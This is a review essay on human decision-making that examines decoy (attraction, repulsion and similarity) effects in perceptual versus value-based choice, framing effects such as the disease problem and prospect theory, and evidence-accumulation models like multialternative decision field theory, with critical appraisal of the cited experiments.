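Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, trace these conflicts to a flaw in the decoys. For example, a target might be 10 units wide and 5 high, a competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. When width and height are compared separately, the target dominates the decoy, but the competitor does not because it is narrower than the decoy. The question, however, is about area. The target and competitor each have an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40, so anyone who sees area at a glance would find the decoy equally inferior to both.

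Their account assumes that people compare options two at a time and keep a rough tally of wins. The target and competitor are equal, so neither beats the other. If the target clearly beats the decoy but the competitor and decoy are hard to compare, the target leads by one win to none, and people tend to choose it. If both clearly beat the decoy, each has one win and the decoy has no effect. Some comparisons can also count more than others, for instance because people make them more often.

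To test this, the researchers needed shapes whose decoys were easier to tell from the target than from the competitor. They drew star-like figures by cutting triangles out of the sides of a rectangle, told participants that the figures were made of sand, and asked which would need the least extra sand to become a square. In the first experiment, 61 students judged pairs of shapes. With stars, they were right 18 percentage points more often when comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor. With rectangles, where they chose the one with the larger area, the difference was about 9 points.

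The researchers then showed sets of three in a triangle, the arrangement that had produced repulsion in 2018. With stars, the target's relative share among 42 students was 53.7 percent, a small but clear attraction effect. With rectangles, the share among 68 students was 50.0 percent, and the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The researchers also found neither attraction nor repulsion when they reanalysed the bar-length data from *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (Spektor, Kellen and Klauer, 2022), in which the same people did a factual and a preferential task.

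The last experiment may explain the difference between rows and triangles. In it, 42 students compared pairs of rectangles placed either level with each other or diagonally, and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7. They found level pairs easier. They also found it easier to compare the decoy with the target than with the competitor, by 0.7 points when the pair was level and by 0.4 when it was diagonal. A row contains only level pairs, while a triangle contains mostly diagonal ones, so a triangle should reduce any advantage the target has.

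The results with stars are good evidence that decoys can sway perceptual judgements when the options are arranged in a triangle. The explanation for the rectangle results is weaker. The first experiment found a gap in accuracy between target pairs and competitor pairs, but in the last one students were right 87 percent of the time on target pairs and 85 percent on competitor pairs, which is not a significant difference. Only the gap in reported difficulty remained. The researchers never compared a row of three with a triangle of three in the same experiment. The stars also came with a harder question than the rectangles, which may matter as much as their shape. A decoy that loses equally to both rivals should have no effect, so the account alone does not explain the repulsion in the 2018 studies. To explain it, the researchers add that attention may favour the comparison between competitor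 and decoy.

The same three researchers tested that idea in *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* (2026). Twenty participants looked for the option whose two bars had the greatest combined length. All three options were blurred. Participants could reveal only two at a time, and they clicked on the larger before both blurred again. On every trial the researchers disabled one of the three possible pairings, then showed each option alone for long enough to equalise total viewing time. The target's relative share was 57 percent when participants could not compare the competitor with the decoy, and 42 percent when they could not compare the target with the decoy.

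So the same decoy can make people more or less likely to choose its target, depending on which comparisons they make. The study had only 20 participants and the reversal was an exploratory finding, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The procedure also encourages the tallying that the theory assumes. Someone who has just clicked on the target several times as the larger of two shapes may choose it at the end for that reason, whereas people looking freely at three shapes do not have to pick the larger one each time they compare two.

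### Shifted answers and wrong answers

Most of these experiments cannot show that a decoy made a judgement wrong, because the leading options were tied or nearly tied. The only certain errors in Trueblood's attraction experiments were choices of the decoy itself, which made up between 5 and 9 percent of choices among suspects and 3 or 4 percent among rectangles with a range decoy. Her participants also never learned whether they were right, and their answers had no consequences. Feedback might have weakened the decoy's effect, but her experiments did not test this.

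A rough calculation suggests how much a decoy could matter when the evidence is unequal. Suppose students would choose the guiltier of two suspects 80 percent of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. When two suspects were tied, the range decoy shifted the odds from even to 56:39, a factor of about 1.4. If it changed all odds by that factor, a decoy resembling the guiltier suspect would raise the share of correct choices to 85 percent, and one resembling the less guilty suspect would lower it to 74 percent. Over many cases with decoys placed at random, the gains and losses would almost cancel, but not if the decoys mostly resembled the less guilty suspect or if somebody chose which decoys to mention.

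*Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys* describes an experiment by Parrish and colleagues that found this pattern in rhesus macaques. The task had a right answer, because the monkeys had to pick the larger rectangle on a computer screen. The rectangles differed in both size and orientation. A decoy that the larger rectangle dominated made the monkeys more accurate, while a decoy with the same orientation as the smaller rectangle made them less accurate.

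Researchers have reported decoy effects in many other animals, including starlings, hummingbirds and dogs (*Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys*). Much of that work concerns food, so it is evidence about preference. In monkeys, the effect has been hardest to find in preference tasks. Parrish and colleagues found no substantial attraction effect when they gave macaques a preference task on a computer, and Cohen and Santos got a similar result with capuchins. Those studies used different tasks and, in one case, a different species, so they do not show that monkeys treat fact and preference differently.

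## Do the two kinds of choice respond to context in the same way?

When choosing among three products, people in the registered report picked the target in about 60 percent of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. In Trueblood's rectangle task, the figure was about 53 percent. The experiments differed in many ways besides the kind of question, so this gap doesn't show that people resist decoys better when a question has a right answer. For example, people choosing products compared numbers or bar graphs, while people judging size saw only shapes. Changing the display can produce a gap this large by itself, as Hasan and colleagues found when they changed the order of the products.

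In their 2021 review, Spektor and colleagues list three factors that can weaken or reverse a context effect: where the options appear on the screen, how long people deliberate, and how concrete the options' features are, meaning how closely people agree on their values. All three tend to vary with the kind of question. For example, people agree on what a price of $40 is more readily than on the height of a rectangle they are looking at. Incentives vary too. Experimenters often pay out gambles for real money, whereas nothing depended on the answers in Trueblood's suspects task.

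In *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, 50 people did 400 trials of the rectangle task in which a decoy had swayed macaques, and the decoy had no reliable effect. The paper concludes that context effects need narrower conditions in perception than in choices about value. But its participants made no choices about value, so this conclusion depends on a comparison across experiments, which can easily mislead. The shapes in this study were unusually far apart, which may have been enough to stop people comparing them.

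### The same bars as lengths and as gambles

A better test keeps the display the same and changes only the question. In a 2022 eye-tracking study, Spektor and colleagues showed 55 people, mostly psychology students in Freiburg, three options arranged in a triangle. Each option was a pair of partly filled bars, one horizontal and one vertical. In one session, participants looked for the option with the greatest combined filling. In the other, at least a week earlier or later, each option stood for a gamble with an even chance of paying the amount shown on either bar. A full bar meant €2, so an option with bars filled to 90 and 45 percent paid either €1.80 or €0.90.

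In the length task, the researchers paid participants for one randomly selected trial, with €2 for choosing the best option, €1 for the second best and nothing for the worst. Someone who wanted the most money on average would choose the same option in both tasks. On the hardest trials, the better of the two leading gambles was worth only 6 cents more on average.

The researchers had predicted a repulsion effect for lengths and an attraction effect for gambles, but they found repulsion in both tasks.

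| Measure | Lengths | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Average response time | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Target's relative share | 48.1% | 48.7% |
| Same, decoy closest to target | 46.1% | 47.8% |
| Same, decoy farthest from target | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| Eye movements between the two bars of one option | 57.6% | 54.6% |

The last row counts only eye movements between the two bars of one option or between matching bars of different options.

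Given the same three options, participants made the same choice in both tasks 55 percent of the time. Spektor and colleagues take this as a sign that people treated the two questions differently, since random choice would give 33 percent and perfect agreement 100. The figure is hard to interpret because nobody did the same task twice. If people had chosen independently in the two sessions, picking the best, second-best and worst options at the observed rates, their choices would have matched about 51 percent of the time. Because people make errors, their choices might not have matched much more often than 55 percent even if they had repeated the same task.

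The repulsion effects are small, and the one for gambles is uncertain. The estimate for gambles was 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 47.5 to 49.8 percent. But some participants had already done the length task and may have kept judging lengths. Among those who began with the gambles, the estimate was the same, though with half as many people the interval widened to include 50 percent, which would mean no effect.

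The counting fault that Katsimpokis and colleagues identified is also a concern here. Suppose someone prefers the wider of the two leading options 70 percent of the time, whatever the decoy. With a wide decoy, she chooses the wide option 56 times, the narrow one 24 times and the decoy 20 times. With a narrow decoy, which appeals to her less, the counts are 63, 27 and 10. With both decoys combined, she chose the target in 83 of the 170 trials where she did not choose the decoy, or 49 percent. This looks like a repulsion effect, although she has shown none. Spektor and colleagues pooled counts when they tested participants individually, and found 20 significant repulsion effects and 3 attraction effects.

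The fault cannot be the whole explanation, because people also chose the target slightly less often than the competitor on easy trials, where they chose the decoy only 2.4 percent of the time. The interval for the target's share on those trials was 48.3 to 49.8 percent for lengths and 48.2 to 50.0 percent for gambles. However, the effect for lengths disappeared in the reanalysis in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. The safest conclusion is that the decoys had very little effect in either task, and that the attraction effect expected for gambles did not appear.

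The individual differences are more informative than the averages. People who leaned away from the target in one task tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.44, 95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.64), even though the researchers had swapped the colours, the positions of the bars and the direction of the triangle between sessions.

People's eye movements were also similar in the two tasks. Those who often looked back and forth within an option when judging lengths tended to do the same with gambles (a correlation of 0.61). The more often someone compared matching bars across options, the more likely they were to choose the target, and the estimated strength of this link was almost identical in the two tasks. In an earlier eye-tracking study of consumer choices by Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart, participants mostly compared options one feature at a time and showed an attraction effect. The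 bar experiment did not control where people looked, so their eye movements may have influenced their choices, but an early leaning towards the target may also have influenced where they looked.

### Near and distant decoys

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *The influence of distance between decoy and target on context effect*. They ran five experiments, each with decoys ranging from slightly worse than the target to much worse. In the two perceptual experiments, where people looked for the largest rectangle or oval, decoys up to 24 percent worse than the target produced repulsion. As the decoys got worse, the effect changed to attraction and then back to repulsion. In the three experiments they call preferential, the order was attraction, repulsion, attraction. When people chose consumer products, for instance, repulsion appeared only with decoys between 64 and 84 percent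 worse than the target.

This evidence that the two kinds of choice respond to context differently is weaker than it first appears, because the perceptual experiments used shapes, the others used numbers, and different people took part in each. Spektor and colleagues, whose decoys were all near the target, think the display is the most likely reason the two studies conflict.

One of the "preferential" tasks in Liao's study was in fact an inference with a correct answer, but its results resembled those for consumer products, not those for rectangles. This is evidence that the difference between fact and value did not produce the two patterns. If it had, the inference results should have resembled those for rectangles.

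Other studies report conflicting results on distance, even when the display is numerical or the question is factual, so a wave with two turning points needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

### Balloons and basketball

Both of those studies looked at choices and tested a limited range of decoys. In their 2025 conference poster, *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments*, Cai and Pleskac tried to cover the whole space of possible third options with a single game. In each round, 1,000 balloons floated down towards two or three rectangles, and the first rectangle to catch one won 100 points. Participants judged one highlighted rectangle at a time. Three separate studies used this game to measure judgments of preference, perception and belief. For each of four pairs of rectangles, every participant saw 27 third rectangles, spread over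 all combinations of width and height.

A third rectangle lowers the chances of the other two, but it should not change the ratio between them if chances depend on area. Cai and Pleskac therefore measured how the ratio of the two judgements shifted. A small third rectangle shifted the ratio in favour of the larger of the original two when it resembled that rectangle in shape, which is like an attraction effect. A large third rectangle did so when it differed from that rectangle in shape, which is like a similarity effect. The pattern looked much the same in all three studies.

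One figure caption pairs the perception study with a question about the chance of winning and the belief study with a question about relative area. The questions are probably swapped, since people can see area but have to infer a chance. The mix-up matters little if all three studies agree, but how firmly they agree is less certain. The intervals for the estimated differences between studies included zero, but were wide enough that part of the pattern could vanish or reverse in one study and not in another. This is weaker evidence of agreement than narrow intervals around zero would be.

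Context can also affect belief outside such games. In one earlier experiment, people thought Nairobi was more likely to lie on the equator when the list of candidates also included Cincinnati and Moscow, which plainly do not. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting NCAA Men's Basketball Rankings*, looked for such effects in forecasts by 113 people who watch American college basketball. Each participant named the two features they thought best predicted a team's ranking, such as offence and defence, and arranged the logos of 50 teams on a map with those features as axes. A program then used each person's map to choose a target, a competitor and a decoy. Participants estimated the probability that each team would finish above the other two, and earned more for accurate forecasts.

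The attraction effect grew stronger when the decoy was far from the target. The similarity effect appeared only at the largest distances, although theory predicts it for options that are nearly alike. Fang and colleagues conclude that people may construct beliefs and preferences in similar ways. Their results are also relevant to the failures with snacks and films, where experimenters usually did not know which features a person had in mind. A decoy may work without printed numbers if experimenters first find out how the chooser sees the options. But the researchers asked only for forecasts. Also asking fans which team they wanted to win, and comparing those answers with their forecasts, would have tested the parallel directly.

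### Grouping by eye

If preferences and perceptions share a mechanism, people prone to a perceptual tendency might also be prone to the matching bias in their choices. Izakson, Zeevi and Levy (2020), in *Attraction to similar options*, tested this with grouping by proximity, the tendency to see things close together as one group. They suspected that people might group a decoy with its target in a similar way, because the two have similar values, and then compare them more.

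In the visual task, participants saw two rows of 12 dots, one after the other. The dots in one row were evenly spaced, while the other row usually had slightly wider gaps after every third dot. People who readily see triplets should notice small gaps. On average, participants needed about 7 extra pixels to tell the rows apart half the time, but this varied from about 3 to 12 between individuals. The same people then chose among gambles described by a chance of winning and a prize. The researchers had already adjusted the gambles to each person's taste for risk, so that target and competitor were about equally attractive.

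Participants chose the target 52 percent of the time in the first experiment, with 38 people, and 53 percent of the time in a preregistered replication with 81. People who noticed smaller gaps tended to choose the target more often (correlations of −0.31 and −0.25), so sensitivity to the gaps accounts for roughly 10 and 6 percent of the variation between people. Several measures of engagement did not explain this link, as they might have if careless participants had both done badly on the dots and chosen gambles at random.

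A low threshold can also come from sharp eyesight or close attention to small differences, and either might make it easier to notice that the target beats the decoy. The link therefore shows that something about how people see is related to how they choose, but that something may not be grouping. The dots task also had no decoy, so it could not show whether the same people are swayed by one when they judge facts.

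Deuschle, Ineson and Cohen (2026) found that a context effect disappeared when they prevented both perceptual grouping and priming, the influence of something a person has just seen on the next response. In a final experiment, grouping affected choices even without priming. They conclude that value itself is a perceptual event. That is a large claim to draw from these results, because disrupting what people see can change the information that reaches a judgement even if the judgement itself is not perceptual.

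### One comparison process or several?

In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues found the familiar context effects with plain rectangles, and argued that a single comparison process may therefore underlie context effects everywhere. On this view, people compare options in pairs, in much the same way whether they are comparing areas, evidence or prices. Alternatively, perception, inference and preference may each handle context in their own way and happen to give similar results in some experiments.

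The case for one process rests mainly on similarities between the two kinds of choice that would otherwise be coincidences, such as the correlations between lengths and gambles. Spektor and colleagues also describe an analysis of eight experiments, on both shapes and products, in which fast answers tended to favour the competitor and slower ones the target. According to Hasan and colleagues, researchers have found with both rectangles and consumer products that people who show the attraction effect tend to show the compromise effect too, and are less likely to show the similarity effect.

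Liao's opposite curves and the contrast between the two sets of gambles are the hardest results for this view to explain. Izakson's printed gambles gave a small attraction effect, while Spektor's bars gave none or a slight reversal. Defenders can reply that the process is the same but the display determines which comparisons people make. The eye movements fit that reply, but it can be used to explain away almost any failure unless someone specifies beforehand which comparisons a given display will encourage. The leading models take the values of the options as given and don't predict which comparisons people will make.

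Separate processes would easily explain the curves but would not explain the correlations well, although a general trait could link the processes. In the bar experiment, participants who took longer were more accurate in both tasks, so they evidently differed in how much care they took. If careful people also compare more features, each person's context effects could be similar across tasks that have little else in common. This would account for some of the correlation of 0.44, but it does not explain why the relation between eye movements and choices was so similar in the two tasks.

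Liao's inference task also makes it harder to draw the line between fact and value. Whether one process or several are involved, these results divide most clearly between amounts people see and numbers they read.

### What the gambles leave out

The closest comparison, between lengths and gambles, was controlled by making the value-based question almost a factual one. Both bars were in euros and each had an even chance of paying out, so it made sense to add them. The researchers could therefore score answers as right or wrong, and they excluded 16 people who too often missed an option that was clearly best. They couldn't do the same with voters, or with patients choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because those choices have no agreed right answer.

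A shared unit may also change how context works. Rath and colleagues describe a model in which people are more likely to compare options feature by feature when the features, such as price and comfort, can't be measured on one scale. This strengthens context effects. Features on a common scale make people more likely to judge each option as a whole, which weakens the effects. If the model is right, turning a value-based choice into a sum removes part of what makes it susceptible to decoys. The balloon game has the same limitation, because anyone who wants points should prefer the rectangle most likely to win them.

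Izakson's gambles come closer to a real choice about value, since people must decide how much risk to accept for a larger prize. But they still know that they want money. Someone deciding whether to move away from an ageing parent for a better job may not know how much weight to give the parent or the job. None of these experiments compared a decision like that with a judgement of fact.

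## Why does wording change choices, and when is that a mistake?

A choice can change even when nobody adds or removes an option. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that a disease was about to reach the United States and would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes for fighting it. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the group chose A.

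A second group of 155 read about Programmes C and D. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although it is the same programme as A, in which 200 of the 600 live and the other 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and an official could reasonably prefer either one, to be sure of saving some people or to keep the chance of saving everyone. But it is inconsistent to prefer the sure programme under one description and the gamble under the other. Each student read only one version, so nobody knows which of them would have switched. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure programme when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths.

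### Gains, losses and a reference point

Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal with their 1979 prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so each survivor counts as a gain. The word "die" suggests one at which nobody dies, so each death counts as a loss.

The theory also assumes that people become less sensitive as the numbers grow. Saving a second hundred people feels like less of an improvement than saving the first hundred, and a second hundred deaths feels like less of an addition. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The formula is usually applied to money, but it can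 illustrate the disease problem too:

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −418 |

The sure programme has the higher value in the first row and the gamble in the second. This reversal comes from the exponent, which makes 600 lives count for less than three times as much as 200. The theory also holds that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight compared with certainty, which strengthens the reversal. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, does not cause it, because the factor of 2.25 that represents loss aversion multiplies both options in the second row.

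### How large are the effects?

The original gap of 50 percentage points was unusually large. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, in which 63 percent of people chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments and pooled every result, found an effect of *d* = 0.60. The measure *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of 0.61 on a similar measure for percentages, compared with about 1.05 for the original 1981 result.

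Attribute framing is simpler because it describes a single feature in positive or negative terms. People rate minced beef as tastier when it is labelled 75 percent lean than when it is labelled 25 percent fat, and they recommend a treatment more readily when they read its survival rate than its mortality rate. Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis of attribute framing, by Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues, which covered 25 studies of food. The overall effect size was 0.47, but it was 0.82 for attitudes and only 0.05 for intentions, so wording may change what people think of a food much more than what they plan to do about it.

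*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When each participant read only one of the two versions, the average effect was 0.50. Small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, so the researchers estimated how many weak results had gone unpublished. Adding 93 such results, all hypothetical, reduced the average to 0.22. That correction is probably too large for the disease problem, which supplied nearly half of the effects, because Many Labs found an effect of 0.60 for that problem without selecting results for publication. The correction may be more accurate for the other moral scenarios.

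### What a speaker's wording gives away

Prospect theory explains the disease problem by people's attitudes to risk, so it explains little about the minced beef example, which involves no gamble. One explanation of attribute framing is that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. Another, query theory, is that the wording determines which side people consider first, and that they think of more reasons for that side. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that manipulating the order in which people considered the two sides reduced the effect of a frame on choice from *d* = 0.92 to 0.39. On either explanation the effect looks like an error, because neither word associations nor the order of someone's thoughts makes the beef better.

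Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie proposed in 2006 that listeners whose choices change with the wording may be reasoning well, because speakers do not choose their words at random. In an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners, in turn, were more likely to infer that a cup had been full when they heard it was half empty. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues add in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017) that wording can reveal a speaker's opinion. For example, people are more likely to report a research team's failure rate if the team is obviously inept.

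Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. But they give a listener the same evidence only if the speaker's choice between them doesn't depend on the facts the listener wants to know.

Suppose nine in ten patients survive a new operation, and a patient thinks the operation is equally likely to be better or worse than the usual treatment. Suppose also that surgeons mention survival 80 percent of the time when the operation is better and 40 percent of the time when it is worse, and otherwise mention deaths. A patient who hears that "90 percent survive" should raise the probability that the operation is better from 1/2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3. A patient who hears that "10 percent die" should lower it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 1/4. Both patients know the same survival rate, but they have good reason to feel differently about the operation. If the surgeon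 had tossed a coin to choose the wording, both should have stayed at 1/2.

This example shows a gap in the usual rule of consistency. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) requires that if people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should have the same preference when they see them separately. But a patient who hears only one of the sentences may learn something from the surgeon's choice of it, which a patient who hears both cannot. The rule holds only if people have the same information each time. The rule that other options should not sway a choice has the same gap, since a buyer can learn about the market from a shop's range.

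### Do these inferences cause the effect?

Wording could change people's beliefs without those beliefs affecting their choices. Leong and colleagues tested whether the two are connected by having different people do different parts of the process. In their first experiment, 414 students in California read about a high-school basketball player whose record was "quite unusual". Some read that he had made 40 percent of his shots, and others read that he had missed 60 percent.

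Some students read one wording and rated the player's value to a college team from 0 to 10. Others read one wording and estimated how often a typical player makes or misses a shot. A third group read both wordings, along with one of those estimates as background information, and then rated the player.

| What students did | "Made" wording | "Missed" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Read one wording and rated the player | 4.93 | 3.42 |
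| Read one wording and estimated the typical share of shots made | 42% | 49% |
| Read both wordings and an estimate from the row above, then rated the player | 5.50 | 4.46 |

The students in the last row all read the same description of the player and differed only in the estimate they received. Their ratings still differed by about two thirds as much as those of students who read different wordings. The effect was *d* = 0.40, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary framing effect, and the two effects did not differ significantly.

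The experiment shows that inferences can produce a framing effect, but not that they usually do. The students who made estimates thought about the typical player because the researchers asked them to, and someone who is only rating a player may not. The question also changed with the wording, since one group filled in the percentage of shots made and the other the percentage missed. If students tended to write numbers below 50 whatever the question, the typical player would have seemed worse in the "made" group even if they had inferred nothing from the wording. The difference in estimates was also barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers included eight students they had excluded, who had given the player's own record as typical.

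The second experiment tested whether wording has less effect on people who already know how well professionals shoot, since they have little to learn from it. Leong and colleagues recruited 364 people online, many of them basketball fans. Each rated a player described as having either made 60 percent of his free throws or missed 40 percent, and a treatment described as one that either 85 percent of patients survived for five years or 15 percent did not. They then took a six-question basketball quiz. Only six of 122 professionals that season had made less than 60 percent of their free throws, so an expert should have recognised a poor record under either wording.

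For the player, the estimated gap between the two wordings was 2.27 points among people who answered no quiz questions correctly, but only 0.56 points among those who got all six right. For the treatment, the gap hardly changed, from 2.46 to 2.38 points, so the fans were not just better at resisting wording in general. Neither word associations nor the order of people's thoughts readily explains why basketball knowledge should matter only for basketball.

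But the researchers could not assign people to be experts. In an unplanned analysis, knowledge reduced the framing effect among women, while men showed no effect at any level of knowledge. Leong and colleagues reply that knowledge cannot weaken an effect that a group does not show. This is true but doesn't explain why men who knew little about basketball drew no conclusion from the wording.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

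Wording can affect a choice by changing what someone believes about an option, or by changing how much they value an outcome they already understand. Beliefs change when, for example, a patient hears that 10 percent of patients die and concludes that the usual treatment is safer. Wording can also change how an official values a programme, even if they know exactly how many people will live and die under it. They may find the same outcome unbearable when it is described as 400 certain deaths and attractive when it is described as 200 certain rescues.

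The patient's conclusion is about a fact, because the usual treatment either is or is not safer. Her inference may be reasonable but false, for instance if a hospital that wants to sell the operation chose the wording. Similarly, a butcher can advertise beef as 75 percent lean even if most beef is leaner. If the patient is wrong, she has misjudged the speaker or the usual survival rate, and the missing figure would correct her mistake.

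The official already has all the figures. If she chooses differently when the wording changes, at least one of her two choices goes against what she wants, unless she is indifferent between the programmes or has no settled preference. An observer cannot tell which choice that is, because the figures don't determine how much risk she should accept for a chance to save everyone.

A researcher could try to separate the two routes by tossing a coin in front of participants to choose the wording. If participants understood that the wording therefore carried no information, any effect through their beliefs should disappear, while any effect on how they value the outcomes should remain. But people may draw conclusions from wording out of habit. Leong and colleagues think that listeners usually do so without noticing, so knowing about the coin might not stop them. It would also help to give everyone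 the usual survival rate and ask what they believe about the treatment. If people with the same relevant beliefs still choose differently, the wording has probably changed how they value the outcomes.

Showing both wordings at once is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. Kühberger describes a 2001 experiment by James Druckman in which participants read that under the sure programme 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. This fits both the belief route, because the speaker no longer chooses one wording over the other, and the valuation route, because the description no longer suggests a single reference point.

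The fuller description also accounts for the other 400 people, whom "200 people will be saved" does not mention. The original description of the gamble, by contrast, gives both possible outcomes. Kühberger reports that the effect disappears when researchers complete the sure option by adding that 400 people will not be saved. It also disappears when they shorten the gamble by omitting the chance that nobody will be saved. In both cases the wording is still about saving people.

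The result with the shortened gamble is hard to explain with prospect theory. In the "saved" version, saving nobody has a value of zero, so mentioning it should make no difference. Kühberger suggests that the incomplete sure option feels purely good or purely bad, and that completing it creates mixed feelings. Some readers may also take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would give them good reason to prefer the sure option.

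People who see both survival and mortality rates don't necessarily make choices halfway between those of people who see only one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both rates were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality rates, as were people who saw only survival rates. A doctor who gives both rates removes the hint in her choice of words but may still affect the decision.

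### After seeing both versions

The information account is weakest at explaining reversals by people who answer both versions. Kahneman and Tversky report that the reversal in the disease problem persists when the same people answer both questions within a few minutes. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, people were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but also wanted to be consistent.

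Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a visual illusion, which can persist after someone has measured the lines. The comparison fits the valuation route well, because someone who has read both versions has all the information either could give her and so has no reason to believe different things about the same programme. Druckman's result does not contradict this, because his participants saw both descriptions within one question rather than answering each version separately.

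Other studies have found framing effects within individuals. McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of *d* = 0.67 in moral experiments where each person saw both versions. That figure cannot be compared with the 0.50 for separate groups, because researchers calculate the two differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four kinds of moral framing effect this way in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

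Training does not seem to help much either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and found that its wording swayed them as much as it swayed other academics. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already knew about this kind of framing did no better.

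Supporters of the information account can explain part of this. If people draw conclusions from wording without noticing, they would not be able to say why their answers differ. Wording may also convey a recommendation, which could influence even someone who knows all the figures. Leong and colleagues therefore expect knowledge to weaken framing effects but not always remove them. However, a recommendation cannot justify choosing differently after reading both versions, because by then the reader has received both recommendations. Supporters accept that some framing effects are not rational, and that people can respond to useful hints and still be swayed for no good reason.

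McDonald and colleagues answer the information account differently. They argue that critics would have to show, case by case, that two descriptions carried different information. They also argue that people are still unreliable wherever the descriptions are equivalent. The demand for evidence is fair, but it applies to both sides, because a study that measures only how choices change cannot show whether the wording gave people a reason to choose differently.

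Animal experiments provide some evidence for the valuation route because they don't use words. In a 2002 study by Marsh and Kacelnik, which Kühberger describes, starlings learned to expect either one or seven pellets of food. They then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and one that gave two or six with equal chance. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings showed a framing effect comparable to the one in humans. But the birds had different experiences, so the study supports the idea of a reference point more than it explains the effect of words.

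Tversky and Kahneman also found a case in which people plainly make a mistake. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. As prospect theory predicts, most people took the sure gain and most gambled on the loss; 73 percent did both. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined odds of each pair to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

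## What happens in the mind when a decoy works?

Psychologists usually explain decoy effects with models of what happens in the mind in the seconds before a choice. Prospect theory can explain why describing an outcome differently changes how people value it, but not why adding a third laptop changes how they choose between the other two.

### Support that builds up

Most of these models come from research on perception. In a standard task, a cloud of dots moves on a screen, some in the same direction and the rest at random, and the observer has to report that shared direction. Her impression at any one instant may mislead her, but as she adds up her impressions, the random movements tend to cancel out. She answers once the total for one direction reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes her slower but more accurate.

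Psychologists call this process evidence accumulation. When a shopper chooses among laptops, each one has a running total of support that changes with what she is considering. In most models, she takes the first laptop whose total reaches a threshold. The models can therefore predict both what she chooses and how long she takes.

If each option's total depended only on that option, no decoy could raise its target's share of choices, just as in the random utility model. A model of context effects must therefore make the support for one option depend on the others. The main models do this in different ways, which are easiest to compare using the bicycle example, where the target scores 40 and 60, the competitor 60 and 40, and the decoy 35 and 55.

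### Inhibition between similar options

Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, extended an earlier theory of two-option choices to larger sets. Theirs was the first model to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects together. At each moment the chooser attends to one feature, and the support for option *i* changes by this rule:

new support for *i* = *s* × (old support for *i*) − sum of *w(i, j)* × (old support for *j*) + *v(i)*

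The number *s* determines how quickly old support fades. The input *v(i)* is the option's score on the feature in view minus the average score of the other options. The weight *w(i, j)* is how strongly option *j* inhibits option *i*, and it is larger for similar options.

If the chooser attends equally to both features, the average input is 2.5 for the target, 2.5 for the competitor and −5 for the decoy, so the inputs alone do not favour the target. But the decoy's support tends to sink below zero, and subtracting a fraction of that negative number from the target's support raises it. If the decoy's support is −10 and its weight on the target is 0.1, the target gains one point. The competitor gains little because it is too different from the decoy.

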